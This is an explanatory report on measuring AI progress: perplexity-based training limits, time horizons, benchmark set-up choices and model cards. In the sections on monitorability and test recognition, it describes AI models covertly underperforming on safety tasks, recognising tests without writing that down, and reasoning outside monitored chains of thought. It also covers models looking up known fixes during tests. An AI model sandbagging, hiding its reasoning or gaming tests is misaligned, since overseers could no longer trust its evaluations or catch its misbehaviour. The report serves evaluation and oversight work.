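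Log-perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Engineers also call L the cross-entropy loss, or the loss. Perplexity is exp(L).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average to a loss of 0.83, so the perplexity is about 2.3. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The last token, which the model predicted badly, adds more to the loss than the other three together.

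A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. With a suitable code, a computer can store a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, but needs three bits if the probability was one eighth. A lower loss therefore means the same text takes up less space.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's own record of this measure on 22 November. It covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Private code reduces the risk of train-test overlap. The team behind GPT-4.5 called the codebase their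 best test of this kind and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", as notes on a discussion with them, *GPT 4.5*, record. (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that Pachocki did not name, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The figures then convert as follows:

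| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Unnamed recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last column is 1 divided by the perplexity, and it equals the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Small differences multiply over a longer text. For a typical line of ten tokens, GPT-3.5 would give the correct line a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and the unnamed model about 1 in 2,000.

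Progress was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though they were almost three years apart. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

### The case for common limits

Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and that later training mostly draws out what is already in the base model. He lists what models could do at different values of the loss. According to Yang's (2026) summary for the Chinese news site DoNews, models could converse fluently at about 0.99 and reason effectively step by step at about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68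 and 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, but says he does not know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would go past the first limit until the field had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The loss is attractive because it doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous ability will come next, and because it would still apply if AI systems took over most of the work of developing new models.

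Pachocki says that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern. Companies don't usually volunteer numbers that help their rivals, so this disclosure is more informative than most.

Pachocki matched losses to abilities after the fact, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. A limit at a loss of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger starts. A limit could still be reasonable, since speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but it wouldn't follow from the number alone that a model just above it is safe.

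Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test set either. Even a perfect predictor could not foresee every variable name a programmer chooses, so the minimum is above zero. If it is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removed only 25%. Pachocki lists the unknown minimum among the measure's weaknesses, and adds that the measure is hard to compare across companies, is not directly linked to practical tests, and omits progress made after pretraining.

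### The acceleration in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate. At the later rate, a model at 0.76 would be followed by one at 0.69 in about five months.

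Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict the loss from the amount of computing:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor, C is the computing used, and A and α are constants. Suppose the floor is 0.50 and each tenfold increase in computing removes 10% of the loss above it. A model with a loss of 0.90 would improve to 0.86 after the first tenfold increase and to 0.824 after the second, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. If the loss falls faster, computing must have grown much more quickly than before, or OpenAI must have found better training methods or data.

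OpenAI's graph plots the loss against dates, so readers cannot use it to separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training computation instead. If the new models lay on the old curve, OpenAI would only have used more computation, and rivals could do the same with enough chips. If they lay below it, methods or data would have improved. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, suspects that efficiency accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Cotra and Denain also say that more data would help interpret the change.

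The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold change, because every model takes the same test and an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all. A more plausible worry is that researchers have used the test for years to decide which training methods to keep, which would favour methods that happen to suit OpenAI's code. Raschka also mentions that some future gains could come from adjusting the proportion of code in the training data. On a test made entirely of code, this could lower the loss without making the model better at predicting a contract or a medical record.

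A second test set, made up of ordinary prose, would help settle both questions. If the loss on prose had also begun to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, neither the choice of code nor repeated use of one test could easily explain the speedup.

### Comparing one developer with another

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve. But Anthropic tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic can't be compared directly with a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI, because one codebase may be more repetitive than the other.

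Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300 nats. If the first model's tokeniser (the program that divides up the text) produces 300 tokens, its loss per token is 1.00. If the second's produces 400, its loss per token is 0.75. A limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company, although the models predict equally well.

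The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. The company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens for the same text, which would raise the loss per token and hide some of the progress.

Percentage falls in loss are a better basis for comparing the two companies than the slopes of their curves. If both models in the example improved from 300 nats to 240, the first company's loss would fall by 0.20 and the second's by 0.15, but both would fall by 20%. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, is therefore only partly right that the slopes can be compared even though the values cannot. Even percentages could mislead if one company's code has a much higher floor.

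Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokeniser problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could quite easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Don't Worry About the Vase adds that comparisons between companies matter less at first than how each company's models change over time.

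These replies largely answer the technical objection, but an outsider would still need access. To recompute OpenAI's figures, they would need the private code and the probabilities each base model assigns to it, but customers normally get only the finished product. A third party with a secret test set would have to run it inside each company or trust the company not to train on it. Pachocki does not say in his essay who would do this. In his article, Kaplan proposes outside evaluators who work within the companies.

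Independent checks would matter more once the measure was used as a limit, because a company approaching the limit would benefit from a high loss. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example of cheating, in which an extremely capable model could assign the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because its loss would include the logarithm of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and train the model a little further to see whether its predictions quickly improved.

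### Gains after pretraining

Kaplan's main objection is that the loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an internal capability index, AECI, which it has also applied to OpenAI's models. The figures below come from oaoage's summary.

| Model | Log-perplexity (OpenAI's test) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
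| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 went through much more training in step-by-step reasoning and scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The size of these gaps means little because points on a capability index don't represent equal steps in capability, but the order of the scores shows that ranking finished models by loss can put the less capable one first.

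In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much progress the loss does not capture. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a public index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, index scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he calculated perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over directly, because a cap would push companies to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

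Other measures of progress sped up while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Their performance made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models could become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They still favour a limit because an incomplete one is better than none and companies could add further limits later. That reasoning can justify a limit, but it can't justify a claim about intelligence based on loss alone. If Ivanov's estimate is about right, a developer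 that reports only its loss leaves out roughly half of what makes its product capable.

### Capability indexes and AI's share of research

An index that combines finished models' results on many tests can capture gains from every stage of training. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of this kind had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

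To recompute the trend, an outsider would need the list of tests, every model's results and the rule for combining them. The rule can affect whether progress looks steady. Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one index. A second index that doubles with every 10 points on the first might give them 2, 4, 8 and 16. Both indexes rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady on the first and accelerates on the second. The finding of "no acceleration" therefore depends partly on how Google DeepMind built its index. It would be more convincing if the trend stayed straight under several reasonable ways of combining the tests.

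Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on research more directly. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The meaning of the 26% figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work and on how the pieces are added up. Suppose a company does 100 tasks. Claude leads 26 that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take five hours each. Claude's share is 26% of the tasks but less than 7% of the hours. The share can also rise without Claude replacing any human work, if Claude runs many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

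A model can rate far more of a company's work than human reviewers could, but it may be too generous to a model of its own family. The February share suggests that the rater seldom credited Claude with tasks that people led, because doing so for one in ten of them would have pushed the share above 1%. This applies to later figures only if the rater and the kind of work stayed the same, and a rater that was accurate when Claude did little may be less accurate when people and AI work together.

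An outsider could not recompute the share without records of Anthropic's research, which the company has obvious reasons to keep confidential, but an auditor could check it without publishing those records. If independent reviewers rated a random sample of 200 pieces of work under the same definition and also found 26%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a quarter of the work from a tenth.

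### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known summary measure from outside the companies. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR produced the original figures. People attempted the tasks and earned bonuses for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR calculated each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and gave the same tasks to 12 language models released between 2019 and 2025.

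METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple version is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to finish a four-hour task, and in this example its horizon at 80% reliability is only one hour.

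Because METR leaves out people who failed, difficult tasks can look shorter than they would be for a typical worker, which makes the models' horizons look shorter too. For example, if three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is two hours. A fourth person who would have needed ten hours runs out of time and isn't counted. If METR had let that person finish, the length would have been three hours.

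The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates from the revised data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's own November 2026 report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. It also reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

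These figures are easier to examine than the companies' own measures. METR explains its method and publishes its data, which allowed an outside writer to calculate the growth rate. It has also published a study by Alexander Barry of how different modelling choices affect the results. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because someone would have to get access to the models and pay skilled people to spend days on each of the longest tasks. The measure also covers mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked, so a model's horizon for legal research or running a laboratory could be very different. Still, a reader knows roughly what a 27-hour software task is, but would need other models' results to interpret a loss of 0.76 or an index score of 149.

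Time horizons can also show what a falling loss means for monitoring. OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki helped to supervise, found that base models with lower perplexity, a measure of loss, reason better without writing their reasoning down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons when they can't write out their reasoning. Two models could both have an ordinary horizon of 20 hours, but without written reasoning one might manage only one-minute tasks and the other one-hour tasks. A monitor that reads the written reasoning would have a much better chance of catching misbehavior by the first.

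## How a benchmark score is produced and what a report must say about it

Most figures in a model report are benchmark scores. To produce one, a tester has to choose the questions, the form of the answers, the help the model gets, the number of tries and the marking method. Two developers can make different choices and publish their results under the same benchmark name.

In April 2025, OpenAI's report on its model o3 included a result from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models using the form of the test it recommends, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the two sets of scores, and o3 looks clearly better than o1 only in SecureBio's.

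### Version, subset and answer format

The main difference was the answer format. OpenAI used a single-answer form, in which the model picks the one correct option. SecureBio recommended a multiple-answer form, in which the model has to identify all the correct options. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being correct in the single-answer form but only about a 7% chance in the multiple-answer form, because there are 15 possible sets of one or more options.

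Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have been saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate strong models. This can happen even at a score of 59% if the remaining questions are flawed or too hard for all the models. The questions also differed slightly, as well as the format, because OpenAI had used an early version of VCT.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer form, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But OpenAI did not explain how this choice might affect the comparison with o1, although it clearly explained this kind of effect for another benchmark in the same report.

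The format can also distort comparisons with people. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's score on the easier form of VCT but no score for human experts. Reed and colleagues added an expert score to Google's chart, but they note that the only one they had came from the harder form. A model could appear to beat the experts in such a chart just because it took an easier test.

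Some developers run only part of a benchmark. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a VCT result for the text-only questions and discloses that this excluded 172 of the 279. Without that detail, readers would compare the score with those of models that had also answered questions about images. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

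A benchmark's name may not identify the questions a model answered. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" to a narrower test called MATH-500. Benchmarks also change over time. Epoch AI lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, has different time and memory limits from version 3.0, and its makers repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy. Removing easy tasks alone lowers scores. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, including the 20 easiest, its score falls to 75% (60 of 80) when those 20 are removed.

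### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The tester then writes the instructions that accompany each question. Epoch AI compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that each worded the instructions differently. The programs also used different settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, chance alone could explain that spread.

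Temperature can matter more on other tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. The model's expected score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it assigns the higher probability, and its expected score rises to 75% even though the model itself has not changed.

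A developer can disclose these settings in a few lines. Epoch AI, for example, states that it uses each model's default temperature and no extra background instructions, and it publishes its code for several tests.

Scaffolds usually have a larger effect than prompts. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested models on 39 tasks that involve rerunning the code behind scientific papers. Two of the models did as follows:

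| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 scores about half as high as Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent, but slightly higher than it with the other scaffolds. The reasoning settings varied between rows, and with 39 tasks, a gap of 2 or 3 points is a single task. But chance probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 44-point drop from Codex CLI to CORE-Agent, and both runs used the same reasoning setting.

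A report must disclose the scaffold even for a strong model, because the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of longer software projects, Claude Opus 4.6's scores with two scaffolds differed by 0.9 points, while those of weaker models differed by 3 to 10. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, then tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, but found otherwise on the harder tasks. There, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points. One scaffold also came with different tools, so its structure may not explain the whole gap.

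Even the programming interface used to connect to a model can affect its score. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, measured a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. An outside tester who used the standard interface might wrongly conclude that MiniMax had exaggerated its score.

### Number of attempts

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are correct:

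pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For 10 attempts with 3 correct:

- k = 1: 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 30%
- k = 5: 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 92%

The same ten answers therefore give a score of 30% or 92%. The benchmark score is the average score over all problems. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply if a model can learn from its earlier failures.

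A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early coding model, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5%, but finding that program required the benchmark's own tests. When the researchers picked the program with the highest average probability per token according to the model, 44.5% of the problems were solved. A customer with no tests would have gained about 7 percentage points from the extra attempts, rather than the 40-point gain in pass@100.

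Some users need every attempt to succeed. In the example with 3 correct answers out of 10, the chance that two attempts chosen at random are both correct is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%.

Another method is majority voting, in which the tester runs many attempts and submits the most common answer. It needs no tests, and it works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always be the most common in 64 attempts, which raises the model's score on that problem from 30% to nearly 100%. A developer should therefore state how many attempts the model made and how the submitted answer was chosen.

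### Computing budget

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computing they use before answering. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% on a software benchmark at its lowest setting and 91.2% at its highest.

The computer that the model works on also affects the score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, scaffold and tasks but six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Raising them further let the model use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

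The leading models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. The advice also applies to Anthropic's own leads, which makes the finding behind it more credible than a complaint about a rival's test would be.

### Grading and averaging

For open-ended answers, the grader is often another language model. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that scores on a medical benchmark changed with the grader. At first, GPT-5.4 graded five models and Claude Opus graded GPT-5.4. When Claude Opus graded all six, the five models' scores fell by 4.4 to 6.8 points.

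When one grader scored every model, the ranking stayed the same but the gaps changed. GPT-5.4, in last place, was 2.7 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 8.5 points under the original grading. Most of the original gap seems to have come from the other models having a more lenient grader.

Coding benchmarks usually rely on automatic tests, which can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accept incomplete programs. These errors partly cancel out, so a total score can look plausible even when many individual grades are wrong.

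The tester also has to decide how to score runs that crash. If a model gets 60 runs right, gets 20 wrong and crashes on 20, its score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the tester excludes them. Starace's 28-point gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes runs affected by a software fault. With crashes counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. A crash is a failure for a customer, but it may reveal little about the model, so both figures are worth publishing.

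### Statistical uncertainty

Even with every choice fixed, a different sample of questions would give a different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions. For a score of 70% on a test of that length, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/33), or 0.080. The margin is about 16 points, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%.

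That range is probably too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method often greatly understates uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends alternatives for small samples.

If o3 scores 44% and o1 scores 35% on about 300 VCT questions, the formula gives a 95% margin of about 8 points on the 9-point gap. The improvement is probably real, but it could be very small. Both models answered the same questions, so SecureBio could narrow the margin by comparing them question by question. Miller recommends this method because models tend to get the same questions right or wrong, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out.

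Related questions need a different correction. A reading test may ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several wrong. On one such test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. A report that gave only the number of questions would make this score look far more precise than it is.

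Asking each question several times removes some of the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The claim "our model scores higher on GPQA-Diamond" is only about the first, but "our model is better at science" requires evidence of at least the second. A margin of error is hard to interpret unless the developer states which kind of accuracy it applies to.

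### Train-test overlap

None of these margins accounts for the possibility that a model was trained on the answers. A developer can check by searching the training data for passages that match the test questions, but a simple search will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders normally can't search the data, so they have to prompt the finished model to find out what it has memorized.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes using GPT-5 to question another model about what it remembered of each problem. GPT-5 was given the problem's description, official solution and tests. It had 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the problem had appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

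OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found that all three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems. For one problem, Gemini gave details of both the solution and the description when given only the problem's identification number. This is good evidence that the models' training data included some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

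In the same audit, engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, extremely difficult or impossible because of flawed tests or descriptions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark. If they can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could not score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memorized answers.

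OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less overlap. It withdrew that recommendation after a later audit showed that SWE-bench Pro was not a sound test despite the low overlap.

A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro under ordinary conditions and 73.0% when testers blocked access to the web and to records of past fixes. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Looking up a known fix is sensible in everyday work, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the model can fix a new bug. Developers therefore need to disclose what a model could look up as well as what was in its training data.

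### Selective reporting

A developer can describe every test accurately and still mislead readers by choosing which results to report. Three disputes from 2024 and 2025 show how this happened with earlier models.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on the voting site LMArena. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The public could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had now released the open one for developers to adapt. It also denied training on test questions.

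Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but readers could easily assume its score belonged to the model they were downloading. Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed some of the study's figures and its conclusion that the practice was unfair. Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

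The dispute over xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 concerned the number of attempts. xAI published a chart in which two Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The Grok results included majority voting over 64 attempts, but the chart omitted o3-mini-high's score under the same method. On first attempts, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini-high. After OpenAI employees objected, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another, so they did not put a rival at a disadvantage.

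Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose until 20 December that OpenAI had funded it. That day, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, far above any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI said it should have been more open and that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It also said OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

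The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different subset of problems for its original score, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the public version for speed and practical use. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Readers could have judged these explanations more easily if OpenAI had published the test conditions with the original score.

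Developers' own figures can be reliable. For the leading models that Epoch AI checked, the companies' GPQA scores did not differ significantly from its own. But GPQA is a small test that can reveal only fairly large differences, and it is simple to run. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, found that developers' latest reports could still use different subsets, scaffolds or reasoning effort for the same benchmark.

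### Models that recognise tests

Testers choose all of these conditions, but some models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which also affects the result. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has seen signs of such recognition in its own models and warns that this can reduce confidence in the results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks.

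A low score from a model that held back is poor evidence that it lacks the ability, because Harding and Sharadin define capability in terms of what a model can do when it tries. The problem is most serious for capability thresholds, where a low score may allow a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a consistent tendency to underperform.

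A developer can at least report how it looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, how often it found them and whether scores differed when it did. For example, a model's written reasoning might mention being tested in 200 of 1,000 runs. If the model succeeds in 50% of those runs and 70% of the others, its overall score is 66%. The model may have held back in the 200 runs, or the tasks that looked most artificial may also have been the hardest. The developer could investigate by giving the model realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same tasks. Written reasoning that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one, because a model can do so without writing it down.

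## Model cards and system cards

Developers publish many of their test results in documents called model cards and system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. In June 2026, Anthropic's card for a single release ran to 319 pages.

### The original proposal

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, presented their proposal for model cards at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to faults that were discovered only after companies had deployed their models. For example, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who then helped show that such systems made far more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women.

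The proposed card has nine sections. "Model details" gives the developer, version, date and licence. "Intended use" covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues compare this section to the warning label on a toy, and one of their sample warnings is not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. "Factors" lists whatever might change the results, such as the age of the people in a photo or the camera that took it.

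The "Metrics" section explains how the developer measured performance and where it set any cut-off. For example, a program that detects toxic comments may give each comment a score from 0 to 1. A low cut-off catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments, so an error rate means little without the cut-off. Two more sections describe the evaluation data and the training data, and the results go under "quantitative analyses". The card ends with ethical considerations, followed by caveats and recommendations. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains ethical considerations as matters like sensitive data and foreseen risks.

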